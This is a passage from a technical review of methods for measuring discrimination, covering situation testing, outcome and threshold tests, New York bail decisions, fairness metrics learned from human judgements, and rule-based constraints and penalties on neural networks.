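D = yᵢ − (share of matched outsiders with a favourable decision)

where yᵢ is 1 if the person got a favourable decision and 0 if not. A negative D suggests discrimination against the person. With income bands of $30,000 to $50,000 and debt bands of $5,000 to $15,000, the woman in the example matches the first three men. The bank approved one of them, so her score is 0 − 0.33 = −0.33.

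Many people have no exact match on a long list of features. Pappadà and Pauli therefore add the features one at a time and keep the last comparison that had matches when a person runs out of them. The result depends on the order of the features, so they repeat the procedure in random orders and average the scores.

They compared this measure, D, with the nearest-neighbour score, using 32 neighbours, on census data about income, New York State parole records and New York City jail records. They first made versions of each dataset without discrimination, either by simulating outcomes from a model that ignored race or by shuffling race among people. They then made versions with extra discrimination by changing up to 10 percent of outcomes in either group. In the census and parole data, D responded clearly to these changes, while the nearest-neighbour score barely changed. When they used the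 two scores to correct the census data before training a classifier, D usually gave more accurate results.

Part of this advantage comes from how the scores are calculated. Changing one woman's approval to a refusal lowers her own D by exactly 1. Her nearest-neighbour score doesn't change, because it leaves out her own outcome, and her neighbours' scores change by only 1/32 each. For the same reason, D is a poor measure of whether a particular woman was discriminated against. If a fair bank approves a third of all applicants at random, every woman it refuses scores about −0.33 and every woman it approves scores about +0.67. The average is zero, as it should be, but two-thirds of the women appear to have been discriminated against.

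D also shifted more when Pappadà and Pauli added a feature that was correlated with race but unrelated to the outcome. They count this as sensitivity, but an irrelevant feature should not change an estimate of discrimination.

### Features that discrimination has already shaped

Matching on more features reduces the risk of omitting an important one, but it can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which banks refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank refuses everyone from one district and approves 60 percent of applicants from elsewhere. If 80 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of White applicants live in that district, the bank approves 12 percent of the Black applicants and 48 percent of the White ones. Within each district, Black and White applicants have the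 same approval rate, so a researcher who controls for district will find no discrimination, even if the bank chose the district because of who lived there.

Income raises a similar problem. If employers underpay women, comparing a woman with men on the same salary leaves out the effect of that underpayment. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) try to include it. They still compare a woman who complains of discrimination with similar women, but they choose men who are similar to the man she would supposedly have been. In their example, a woman earning $35,000 becomes a man earning $50,796 with a larger bank balance.

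The calculation requires an equation for each variable and a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the loan example, sex affects salary, sex and salary affect the bank balance, and the bank bases its decision on salary and balance. The computer first works out how the woman's salary and balance differ from what the equations predict for women. It then changes her sex in the equations and recalculates both numbers, keeping those differences.

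Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, that the arrows in the causal graph form no loops, and that personal differences simply add to the predicted values. They also assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected characteristic. They acknowledge that there is no true graph to check against and suggest having experts and the people affected agree on one. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that such counterfactuals make sense for race.

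Bonchi and colleagues instead learn a graph from the decision records. They allow an arrow from one event to another only if the first comes earlier and the second is more likely when the first occurs, and they penalise graphs with too many arrows. But an analyst has to supply the order of events, and a hidden common cause can produce an arrow that meets both conditions.

Alvarez and Ruggieri compared their method with ordinary situation testing on 5,000 invented loan applicants and on 21,790 real law school applicants, to whom they applied an invented admissions rule. With 15 neighbours in each group, the methods flagged these numbers of people:

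| People tested | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,712 women applying for loans | 55 | 288 |
| About 3,500 non-white law applicants, for race | 33 | 256 |
| About 9,500 female law applicants, for sex | 77 | 78 |
| About 1,800 non-white women applying to law school, for race and sex jointly | 14 | 130 |

When they instead required counterfactual discrimination by race and by sex in separate tests, they found only eight of the non-white women. Testing one characteristic at a time can therefore miss most of the people a joint test would flag.

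The invented bank in the loan example adds each applicant's salary to five times their balance and approves anyone above $225,000. Sex plays no part in the decision, so d(x) is zero for every applicant. By that standard, even the 55 cases from ordinary situation testing are false alarms. In those cases, the neighbouring men were slightly richer than the neighbouring women, and the bank's cutoff happened to fall between their average totals of about $227,900 for the men and $224,800 for the women.

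In the 233 cases that only the counterfactual method flagged, the bank had refused 99 percent of the men whose finances were similar to the women's, but only 5 percent of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals. These cases measure how a pay gap that arose elsewhere affects the bank's decisions under a neutral rule. That can be relevant to indirect discrimination under EU law, which Alvarez and Ruggieri had in mind, but it differs from the contact gap in a correspondence test.

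Their confidence intervals are also too narrow when everyone in a group has the same outcome. For one woman, the bank refused all 16 women in her comparison group and none of the 16 men. The formula gave a 95 percent interval from 1.00 to 1.00, though groups this small cannot rule out other values.

### Outcome tests

Some records also show how a decision turned out, such as whether a borrower repaid. Gary Becker proposed using these outcomes to avoid the problem of omitted variables, since the researcher then does not need to know everything the decision-maker saw. If a bank lends only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its White ones. If police search Black drivers on weaker evidence, those searches should find contraband less often than searches of White drivers.

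*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can fail. Suppose White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. They will find contraband on 75 percent of the White drivers they search and 50 percent of the Black drivers. The outcome test then indicates discrimination against Black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to everyone. The test fails because it compares success rates averaged over everyone searched, when discrimination concerns the lowest level of suspicion that leads to a search.

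Comparing search rates as well as the rates at which searches find contraband does not always show which group is disadvantaged. Simoiu and colleagues describe a case in which officers search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. These figures fit a search threshold of 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers, which would disadvantage red drivers. But if the risk varies more among blue drivers, the same figures also fit a threshold of 25 percent for blue drivers, with the red threshold still at 30 percent, which would disadvantage blue drivers.

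Their solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. For each race in each police department, there are three unknowns (the threshold and the average and spread of risk) but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues make up the difference by assuming that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race with one for department. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

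| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

In Raleigh, police found contraband in 16 percent of searches of Black drivers and 13 percent of searches of White drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against White drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against Black drivers, because it estimates that police searched them when the chance of finding contraband was above 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for White drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think bias against Black drivers is more likely, partly because police more often searched Black drivers after seeing suspected contraband, which made those searches unusually successful. But the estimated thresholds depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions,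 which the stop data alone cannot confirm.

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) make a weaker assumption and accept a less detailed answer. They assume that as applicants' estimated chance of repaying rises, the share who belong to a given group either rises throughout or falls throughout. Under this assumption, if a bank used one standard for everyone, the more creditworthy group would get more loans and repay more often. So if a group gets fewer loans but repays more often, the bank must be holding it to a higher standard.

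The assumption roughly held in the lending, education and criminal justice data they checked. It rules out cases like the red and blue drivers, where risk is much easier to judge in one group. In 2.8 million California police stops from 2022, the test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 of 56 agencies, and against Hispanic people by 32. However, the test gives only the direction of discrimination, so it cannot supply the values of d(x) that a network would need.

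### Bail judges in New York

All outcome tests also have a selection problem, because the decision affects which outcomes can be observed. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a court can't know whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed a hearing. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, addressed this problem using cases from New York City, where a rota assigns judges to bail hearings almost at random. They studied 595,186 cases before 268 judges between 2008 and 2013.

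The question was whether judges released White and Black defendants at different rates when the defendants were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Answering it required knowing what share of each group would miss court or be rearrested if judges released everyone. Because the records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved, they only narrow that share to between 20 and 44 percent for White defendants and between 23 and 54 percent for Black defendants.

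If one judge released everybody, her cases would show both shares, because the rota gives her a typical mix of defendants. No judge does, but some release nearly everybody. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants they released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100 percent. Their most cautious estimates of the shares were 34.6 percent for White defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

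These shares make it possible to split each group by how its members would behave. A rough calculation from the citywide totals shows how:

| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 points |
| Released, then missed court or rearrested | 20.4% | 23.1% | |
| Would do so if everyone were released | 34.6% | 43.6% | |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 points |
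| Release rate among those who would | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 points |

For White defendants who would neither miss court nor be rearrested, the release rate is (76.7 − 20.4) / (100 − 34.6), or 86.1 percent. About 39 percent of all defendants would do at least one of these, so the weighted average of the last two gaps is 4.7 points. The remaining 2.5 points of the original gap reflect the difference in risk between the groups.

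Arnold and colleagues also compared defendants in the same court at the same time, which lowered the original gap to 6.8 points. They attribute 4.2 of those points, or 62 percent, to the judges' decisions. Two other ways of extending the curve gave 5.4 points. The discrimination would disappear only if about 52 percent of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released, a rate far above any they estimated.

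When Arnold and colleagues also controlled for criminal history and the type of charge, their estimate fell from 4.2 to 3.5 points. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on arrest records will pass on that disparity, and controlling for those records will hide it. The measure of risk is not free of discrimination either, because rearrest also depends on the police. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to the discrimination that the bail decision adds.

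The estimates also varied in ways a model might learn. About 87 percent of judges favoured White defendants, and the standard deviation between judges was 3.7 points. The gap was smaller among newly appointed judges and more lenient ones. Shrunken estimates from the first half of a judge's cases predicted the second half with a slope of 0.86, so a judge whose early estimate was 5 points worse than average was typically about 4.3 points worse later.

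### When records can supplement experiments

The simplest way to use records would be to train one network on them and the experimental data together, but if the records far outnumber the experimental data, the network would learn almost all of their bias. Suppose 20,000 test applications show the true gap of 2 points, while 2 million records show a gap of 5 points because they omit a relevant difference between the groups. The pooled estimate would be 4.97 points.

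Records can supply labels directly if they contain everything the decision-maker used, as an automated lender's logs might. Comparing close enough matches then estimates d(x), but misses redlining and other indirect discrimination. A rota like New York's can also make records usable, if there are many decision-makers and someone recorded the relevant outcome. The label is then the difference in treatment between people who would behave alike, whereas d(x) compares people with the same visible features, so a network should have a separate output for each.

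Researchers could still use ordinary hiring records to train a network's estimate of the average reply rate, which doesn't require random assignment, and use the experiment to estimate the gap. Because the experimenters assigned names at random, an error in the average makes the estimate of the gap noisier but doesn't bias it. The possible gain is modest, since the average accounts for only about a quarter of the noise.

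Researchers could also use gaps estimated from records to predict the results of new correspondence tests. They might rank employers by the gaps in their hiring records, send matched applications to all of them, and check whether the gaps in replies follow the same order. If they do, the network can use the gap from records as an input, weighted according to the experiment's results. This would still take tens of thousands of applications, and it would work only for decisions that researchers can test with fictitious people.

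## Training a model on people's judgements of discrimination

Situation testing on records needs weights for features such as income and debt, and people could help set these weights by saying which applicants deserve the same treatment. People could also rate how discriminatory each case looks, and a network could learn from their ratings. Researchers can collect ratings for any case they can describe, including bail hearings and police stops. But the network learns to predict the raters' opinions, which may differ from what judges or employers do.

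### Beliefs as truth values

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, propose a way to build a measure from such beliefs. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Let e be the degree to which people believe an outcome is discriminatory, and s the degree to which the case involves a protected group. The people consulted decide what s means, which might be the group's share of the population or its social separation from everyone else. Bias is the degree to which both statements hold, which is at most s ⋆ e, where ⋆ is the logic's version of "and".

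There are several versions of "and". If nobody has rated the case, researchers can calculate e from the two groups' results, and that formula also depends on the logic. Suppose employers contact 25 percent of White applicants and 23 percent of Black applicants, and s is 0.95:

| Logic | Rule for "and" | Discrimination, e | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Take the smaller value | 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 | 0.77 |
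| Product | Multiply | 1 − 0.23/0.25 = 0.08 | 0.076 |
| Łukasiewicz | Add, subtract 1, and replace a negative result with 0 | 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02 | 0 |

The same replies can indicate severe bias, slight bias or none. The Gödel figure is high only because employers contact few applicants from either group. It would still be 0.75 if they contacted 25 percent of each.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest choosing the logic by asking people how confidence should fall as uncertain statements accumulate. The answer could decide whether the bias is 0.77 or zero, though few people would guess this. If people say that enough uncertain statements should make the whole chain false, the choice is Łukasiewicz logic. If they say the chain is as strong as its weakest link, the choice is Gödel logic, and if they say some truth always remains, it is product logic.

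In Łukasiewicz logic, bias is zero whenever e is no larger than 1 − s, so when s is 0.95, any gap of up to five percentage points counts as no bias. Tolerances therefore have a meaning, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos find lacking in current practice. Many developers accept relative differences of up to 20 percent, a figure they take from guidance on unequal selection rates and apply to quite different problems without justification. But the logic gives odd results if s is the group's share of the population. Bias against a group that makes up 5 percent of the population would be zero unless the gap exceeded 95 percentage points.

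### A network fitted to five cases

An appendix to the paper gives an example with invented ratings. Stakeholders look at five sets of hiring results for two groups and rate the discrimination in each. The researchers choose measurable quantities that might correspond to the ratings, here the absolute and relative differences between the groups' hiring rates. They train a small network to predict the ratings from these two differences, and ask the stakeholders whether they can accept any remaining deviations from their ratings.

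The network reproduced four of the five ratings, and the imaginary stakeholders accepted a small deviation on the fifth. The network rated an employer that hires a fifth of one group and nobody from the other at 40 percent, the same as one that hires half of one group and a quarter of the other.

This example shows only that a network can reproduce five invented numbers. The network appears to have 64 hidden units, which would give it 257 adjustable weights, far more than it needs to memorise five answers. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos acknowledge that they simplified by using the same five cases for training and validation. The example therefore provides no evidence that real people would give consistent ratings, that two quantities are enough to predict those ratings, or that the network would be right about a new case.

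The researchers apply the network to a sixth case, with a relative difference of 23 percent and an absolute difference of zero. This is impossible by the paper's own formulas, because two equal rates have no relative difference either. One of the five training cases has the same fault. The network rates the sixth case at 19 percent, and the researchers combine this rating with a clause meant to allow for business necessity. The system then counts as entirely fair. Without the clause it would count as entirely unfair, since fairness in Gödel logic can only be 0 or 1. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos warn about both problems and suggest working with bias, which varies continuously.

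### Asking who should be treated alike

Other researchers start from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, which requires a measure of similarity. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that even experts find it hard to say how similar two people are, but easier to say who is equally deserving. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask only whether person i is more like j or k. They prove that their algorithm recovers the underlying measure if the answers follow a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons.

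The measure is usually a weighted distance,

distance = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

where x and x′ list the two people's features and M is a table of weights learned from the judgements. If people consider a $10,000 difference in debt as serious as a $30,000 difference in income, debt gets nine times the weight of income, because the formula squares the differences. Weights like these could replace the arbitrary ones in situation testing on records.

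Several experiments use the records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had 20 former jurors rate the risk posed by 200 defendants. They learned distances from 140 defendants and tested these distances on the other 60. When used to order defendants by similarity, the learned distances agreed with the ratings much more than an unweighted distance did, but they were only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. The jurors rated risk rather than fairness, so the learned distances can reproduce their prejudices, just as weights learned from a bank's decisions can reproduce the bank's.

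In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should get the same prediction. The researchers imposed the resulting 1,432 constraints on a model that predicts reoffending. Some students' constraints barely reduced the model's accuracy, while others pushed it towards random guessing. Even among students who each wanted equal predictions for about 16 pairs, the resulting error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. About a quarter of the constraints seemed to cause all of the loss in accuracy.

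Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, used online comments to test whether a network can learn such judgements well enough to apply them to new cases. They changed the group that a comment mentioned, for instance from Christians to Muslims, and asked crowdworkers whether a moderator should treat both versions alike. They then trained a language network on 5,490 labelled pairs, about a thousand times as many labels as in the fuzzy-logic example, and tested it on 500 more.

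Most raters wanted equal treatment for 78.8 percent of the test pairs, so a program that always answered "alike" would be right 78.8 percent of the time. The most accurate version of the network was right 81.1 percent of the time but recognised only 29 percent of the exceptions. A more sensitive setting recognised 47 percent of them but lowered overall accuracy to 78.3 percent. The exceptions can be subtle. For example, raters often objected when "boys" became "Hindus" in a remark about fishing trips, because the new version sounds like mockery.

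### Surveys of perceived discrimination

Governments also ask people about their own experiences of discrimination. Spain's equality ministry published the fifth edition of its survey of potential victims in February 2025. It covers 2,200 people from nine ethnic and racial groups, up from 556 in 2010 (Suso Araico, Morel Rioseco and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Racism in Spain*). That averages about 240 per group, enough to estimate a percentage to within about six percentage points. Surveys of the general population reach far fewer members of minorities. Those in the OECD's *Combatting Discrimination in the European Union* have 500 to 2,000 respondents per country, sometimes including only a handful from an at-risk group.

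According to the OECD, more than half of people in the EU who identify as part of a racialised community, a religious minority, or the disabled or LGBTI population report having experienced discrimination in the past 12 months. This is compatible with a small contact gap, because the survey measures how many people experienced any discrimination over a year, while the gap is measured per application. Someone with a 2 percent chance of losing each application to discrimination has a 45 percent chance of losing at least one that way if they send 30.

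Victims of discrimination usually can't see how other applicants fared. In the Madrid rental test, Wei Chen failed to get a positive reply from 18.9 percent of landlords, and Antonio García from 11.5 percent. If no landlord preferred Wei Chen, discrimination caused 7.4 of those 18.9 percentage points, or 39 percent of his failures. A real applicant in his position would then be wrong about 61 percent of his failures if he always blamed discrimination, and about 39 percent if he never did. The OECD cites evidence that people under-report discrimination more often than they over-report it.

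Correspondence tests also can't detect harms that occur after hiring. The EU's fundamental rights agency interviewed 237 women employed as domestic workers, and almost all described bullying, harassment, abuse or violence by their employers or the employers' families. These women had all been hired, so a test of replies would have counted them as successes.

The OECD also uses self-reports to explain inequality. Once its researchers take reported discrimination into account, at-risk groups and the general population have similar outcomes, which they interpret as a sign that discrimination causes the disparities. Among people at risk because of their ethnicity or skin colour, 50 percent of those who reported discrimination feared losing their job, compared with 40 percent of those who did not. But insecure workers may also be quicker to notice or suspect discrimination. Identifying who suffers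 discrimination would therefore require other evidence, because a network trained on these answers would learn who reports it.

### When raters disagree

Raters can agree about the facts of a case and still disagree about what the court should decide. When Wang and colleagues' jurors considered a defendant extremely likely to reoffend, they granted bail 19 percent of the time on average. Some never granted it, while one granted it in 76.5 percent of such cases. A single average rating of how harshly a court treated someone would mix differences in raters' beliefs with differences in their standards.

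Majority votes remove most of the dissent among raters. In a separate sample, Dorner and colleagues had nine raters judge each of 720 comment pairs. About 85 percent of individual answers called for equal treatment, but the majority called for it in about 96 percent of pairs. Majority votes can remove more disagreement when raters judge degree. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), all five raters agreed on the severity of only 4.1 percent of the 9,553 Instagram comments that most of them considered bullying.

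Averaging the ratings keeps more information, but the average depends on who is in the panel. Suppose eight of ten raters put the discrimination in a case at 0.1 and two put it at 0.9. The average is 0.26, which none of them believes. If the researcher had recruited equal numbers from the two camps, the average would be 0.5, even though the employer had behaved the same way. A network that minimises squared error learns this average, so its estimates also depend on the panel.

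Bisharat and colleagues instead predict what share of raters will choose each label. They could get most of the benefit by adjusting an existing model's probabilities, without retraining it. On an irony dataset, this brought the predictions closer to both men's and women's judgements, but it did not narrow the gap in how well the model matched the two groups. Because a single set of shares doesn't show which group gave which answer, a network for discrimination would need a separate output for each group of raters, and researchers would have to record which group each rater belonged to.

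Anyone training a model on people's judgements must still decide whose judgements to use. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) avoids the problem by assuming a knowledgeable arbiter free of explicit biases. Actual panels have consisted of students and crowdworkers, few of whom would be affected by the decisions. People with direct experience may notice more, but they disagree with one another. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models treat disability, four raters ranked the types of harm almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest ratings to harms related to their own disability. That could reflect expertise or a lower threshold for calling something harmful, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

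The procedure for settling disputes also affects the labels. The *DisaBench* raters disagreed about whether 143 of 525 model responses were harmful, and a fifth rater decided those cases. The share of responses labelled harmful was 17.5 percent among the undisputed cases and 23.6 percent overall. The fifth rater supplied 57 of the about 124 harmful labels.

### How large a gap is acceptable

Human judgements are most useful for deciding how large a gap between groups is tolerable. A correspondence test can show that employers contact 25 percent of one group and 23 percent of another, but not whether that two-point gap is tolerable. Experts usually apply the four-fifths threshold or allow a gap of up to ten points, according to Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*. The two-point gap would pass both tests. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to set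 their own limits for a credit-rating system. Their limits varied but were stricter than the experts', and they also wanted to compare groups that no law protects. The sample is too small to show what the public thinks.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, uses many small judgements to estimate how large a difference in risk scores people tolerate between similar defendants. Ten annotators first judged whether the defendants in each pair were similar, for 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of White defendants. Thirty Black and 30 White respondents then saw 200 similar pairs each, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a difference of 3.9 percentage points, and the typical White respondent a difference of 6.3 points. The gap between the two groups may be due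 to chance or to the cases, because each group judged defendants of its own race.

Both people in every pair in the study were of the same race, so these tolerances can't serve as limits on racial discrimination. As Shah points out, a system could satisfy limits within each group while giving everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. To set limits on racial discrimination, researchers would have to ask about differences between the groups, for example whether it is acceptable for an employer to contact 25 of 100 White applicants and 23 of 100 equally qualified Black applicants.

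A network could then have one output for the gap, trained on replies from experiments, and another for the tolerance, trained on people's judgements. A different panel would change the tolerance but not the estimated gap. Regulators could compare the two to decide which gaps to investigate first, though a tolerance would not make direct discrimination lawful.

The tolerance should apply to decisions, because scores are easy to manipulate. When Shah moved every defendant's score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5, all the observed violations of the respondents' limits disappeared. No decision changed, because every defendant stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff.

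## Rules placed on the network and its training data

A limit on acceptable gaps takes effect only when someone builds it into the system that produces the estimates. In *Towards Regulated Deep Learning*, García-Camino (2019) proposes writing such requirements as explicit rules that a program enforces while a neural network trains and runs. He posted the paper in December 2019 and had revised it seven times by July 2025. The original version defines a rule language and shows how to describe a small network in it. It reports no experiment and contains no model of discrimination, so anyone applying the language to employers and landlords has to devise some of the method themselves.

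### Artificial teachers and a shared state

The language comes from research on electronic institutions, which are online environments, such as auctions, where independent programs interact under enforced rules. In García-Camino's version, some of these programs are artificial teachers, which supply the network's inputs. In a discrimination project, each university that runs correspondence tests might have its own artificial teacher.

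The teachers and the network work from a shared state, a list of the facts that hold at the moment. When a teacher supplies something, that is an event, and several events can happen at once. Five types of rule determine how events change the list:

| Type of rule | Effect | Possible use with discrimination tests |
|---|---|---|
| Event-condition-action | Changes the state when certain events happen and certain facts hold | Store a test when both replies arrive |
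| If | Changes the state whenever certain facts hold | Mark a type of job as ready for an estimate once it has enough tests |
| Ignore | Treats certain events as if they had not happened | Drop data from a suspended teacher |
| Prevent | Keeps certain facts out of the state | Withhold an estimate for a small group |
| Force | Treats certain events as if they had happened | Record "no reply" after 30 days |

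García-Camino uses an auction to illustrate the difference between obliging and forcing. When a program wins an item, the institution can wait for payment and penalise the program if it misses the deadline. If the institution controls the program's balance, it can also take the money itself and record the payment as a forced event.

A force rule is riskier with data than with money. Kline and colleagues counted silence after 30 days as no contact, and a force rule could safely do the same. But if a teacher must supply the reply to a second application that nobody sent, a force rule would fabricate an employer's decision. In that case, the institution should penalise the teacher and leave the reply missing from the data.

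### A perceptron written as a rule

A perceptron is the simplest kind of network unit, a single weighted sum that outputs 1 if it passes a threshold. García-Camino writes it as an event-condition-action rule. With two inputs and the names spelled out, the rule looks like this:

```
on input(A, layer1), input(B, layer1)
if calculate(A, B, Y)
do add(output(Y, layer1))
```

The first line waits for teachers to supply the inputs A and B to layer 1. The second calls a program in the logic language Prolog that calculates the output Y. The third adds that output to the shared state. To build a second layer, García-Camino uses one such rule for each perceptron in the first layer, followed by an if-rule that takes the perceptrons' outputs from the state and calculates the final result.

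Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, whether a job is in retail (weight 0.6) and whether it involves customers (weight 0.5), and a threshold of 0.55. It outputs 1 for a retail job that doesn't involve customers and 0 for an office job that does. The rule as written could fail to distinguish these jobs. Each event includes a value and a layer but not the feature the value describes, so a working version would need to label the inputs.

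The rule includes the weights only implicitly, in the word "calculate". It controls when the calculation runs and where the result goes, but does not specify how training should change the weights. A language network can have billions of weights, so it is more sensible for a developer to put rules on the network's inputs and outputs than on each unit.

The language also runs only forwards, working out the next state from a starting state and a series of events. It cannot infer missing earlier facts from the final state. If an estimate looks suspicious, the rules can identify which tests produced it only if they recorded that information at the time. García-Camino had tested the language on software for electronic institutions, where such record-keeping is routine.

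### An illustrative rule set

Imagine that a regulator trains a network on correspondence tests from several universities. These four rules are invented for illustration, in a simplified form of García-Camino's notation:

```
1. ignore reply(T, V, G, R)
   if suspended(T)

2. on reply(T, V, white, R1), reply(T, V, black, R2)
   if registered(T, V)
   do add(pair(T, V, R1, R2))

3. prevent estimate(K, D)
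   if pairs(K, N) & N < 400

4. ignore request(U, K)
   if purpose(U, sanction)
```

Rule 1 discards all data from a suspended teacher. Rule 2 stores a test only if the employer's replies to a White and a Black name arrive together from a registered vacancy, so an application without a matched comparison never becomes training data. Rule 3 withholds the estimated gap in replies for any kind of case with fewer than 400 pairs. Rule 4 refuses users who want an estimate in order to punish a company, because a prediction for an untested company describes similar companies rather than that one.

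Such rules make the training data easy to trace. Every stored pair records its teacher's name, so if one university turns out to have mixed up its names, the regulator can remove that university's pairs and retrain the network. The rules also make the network abstain reliably. A network trained to express doubt might still give a confident answer about a group that rarely appears in its training data, but rule 3 blocks that answer regardless of the network's weights. Rule 4 is weaker because users can lie about their purpose.

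The rules do not ensure that a test is valid. A pair still passes rule 2 if a name signals poverty as well as race. A project that sends only weak résumés also passes, although strong ones might have reversed the gap. Rule 3 does not guarantee a precise estimate either. With contact rates of 25 and 23 percent, 400 pairs give a standard error of about three percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap. A stricter threshold would prevent the network from giving estimates for small minorities, whose treatment researchers already know least about.

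Rule 2 can even introduce an error of its own. Suppose employers call back 12 percent of White applicants and 10 percent of Black ones, and close the vacancy as soon as they have called anyone. The teacher sends the two applications in random order, but cannot send the second if the vacancy has closed:

| | White name first | Black name first |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy still open for the second application | 88% | 90% |
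| Callback rate for the second application | 10% (Black name) | 12% (White name) |

In the complete pairs, the first applicant never gets a call. Across both application orders, White applicants get calls in 6.1 percent of these pairs and Black applicants in 4.9 percent. The gap is 1.1 points, just over half the true gap of 2 points. Comparing only the first applications, including those from incomplete tests, would give the true gap, because the random order makes those two groups comparable.

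Few employers close a vacancy so quickly, but the example shows that a rule can be perfectly enforced and still require the wrong thing. Rule 2 would be better if it required a record of random assignment and kept the incomplete tests in the data.

### Fairness penalties

Regularisation, despite the similar name, works quite differently. It adds a penalty to the error that training minimises, so the network can violate the requirement if doing so improves its accuracy enough. Tartaglione and Grangetto (2020), in *A non-discriminatory approach to ethical deep learning*, use a penalty to hide a characteristic such as ethnicity from part of a network. Training minimises

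J = ηL + γR

where L is the error on the task, R is the penalty, and η and γ set the balance between them. The first part of the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the second part uses that list to make the prediction. R is large when people from the same ethnic group have similar lists. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3) but zero for (3, 0) and (0, 4).

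Tartaglione and Grangetto trained a network to recognise people's sex from more than 20,000 photographs while hiding which of five ethnic groups they belonged to. The penalty term, R, fell from 0.78 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 93.8 to 91.8 percent. In a simpler experiment, a network was trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even without revealing the digit. When they applied a light penalty to the first layer, accuracy stayed at 99.3 percent, but R fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. A penalty a thousand times heavier reduced R to 0.04 and accuracy to 95.5 percent.

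*Estimating Social Discrimination from Empirical Tests with Regulated Deep Learning* used a clustering program to check whether the ethnic groups were hidden. The program sorted the lists of numbers into five clusters. One cluster matched the Asian group without the penalty, but no cluster matched any group with it. This check is weak because a program trained to recognise ethnicity might succeed where clustering fails. The paper also reduced each list from 968,000 numbers to ten before clustering, which could have discarded the numbers that indicated ethnicity.

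A more basic problem is that the penalty can be zero even when the lists reveal each person's group. Tartaglione and Grangetto reason that if the lists within a group are completely dissimilar, nothing can identify the group. In a counterexample with four people, the two members of group A have the lists (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the two members of group B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The penalty is zero, yet the first two numbers add up to 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. The second part of the network could easily learn that sum.

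Even a penalty that worked would suit a network that makes decisions better than one that estimates discrimination. Suppose the true gap is d and a developer penalises the size of the estimate:

(estimate − d)² + λ × estimate²

The best answer is then d / (1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the network's estimate of a true two-point gap is one point. Penalising how much the gap varies from case to case does not shrink the estimate towards zero in this way.

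### Checking decisions against norms

A third approach leaves the network alone and checks its decisions afterwards. Criado, Ferrer and Such (2021), in *Attesting Digital Discrimination Using Norms*, express anti-discrimination law as prohibitions that people without statistical training can read. Their norms forbid a system to:

- use a protected characteristic as an input (explicit direct discrimination)
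- use inputs that reveal a protected characteristic (implicit direct discrimination)
- give one group an outcome at less than a fraction x of another group's rate (indirect discrimination).

Users can add exceptions. A fire service might permit a fitness test even though the results are related to sex, and a religious school might consider religion when hiring a religion teacher. An algorithm checks past decisions against the norms and lists the violations, along with every exception and the chosen value of x, so someone who disagrees with an exception can see it and object.

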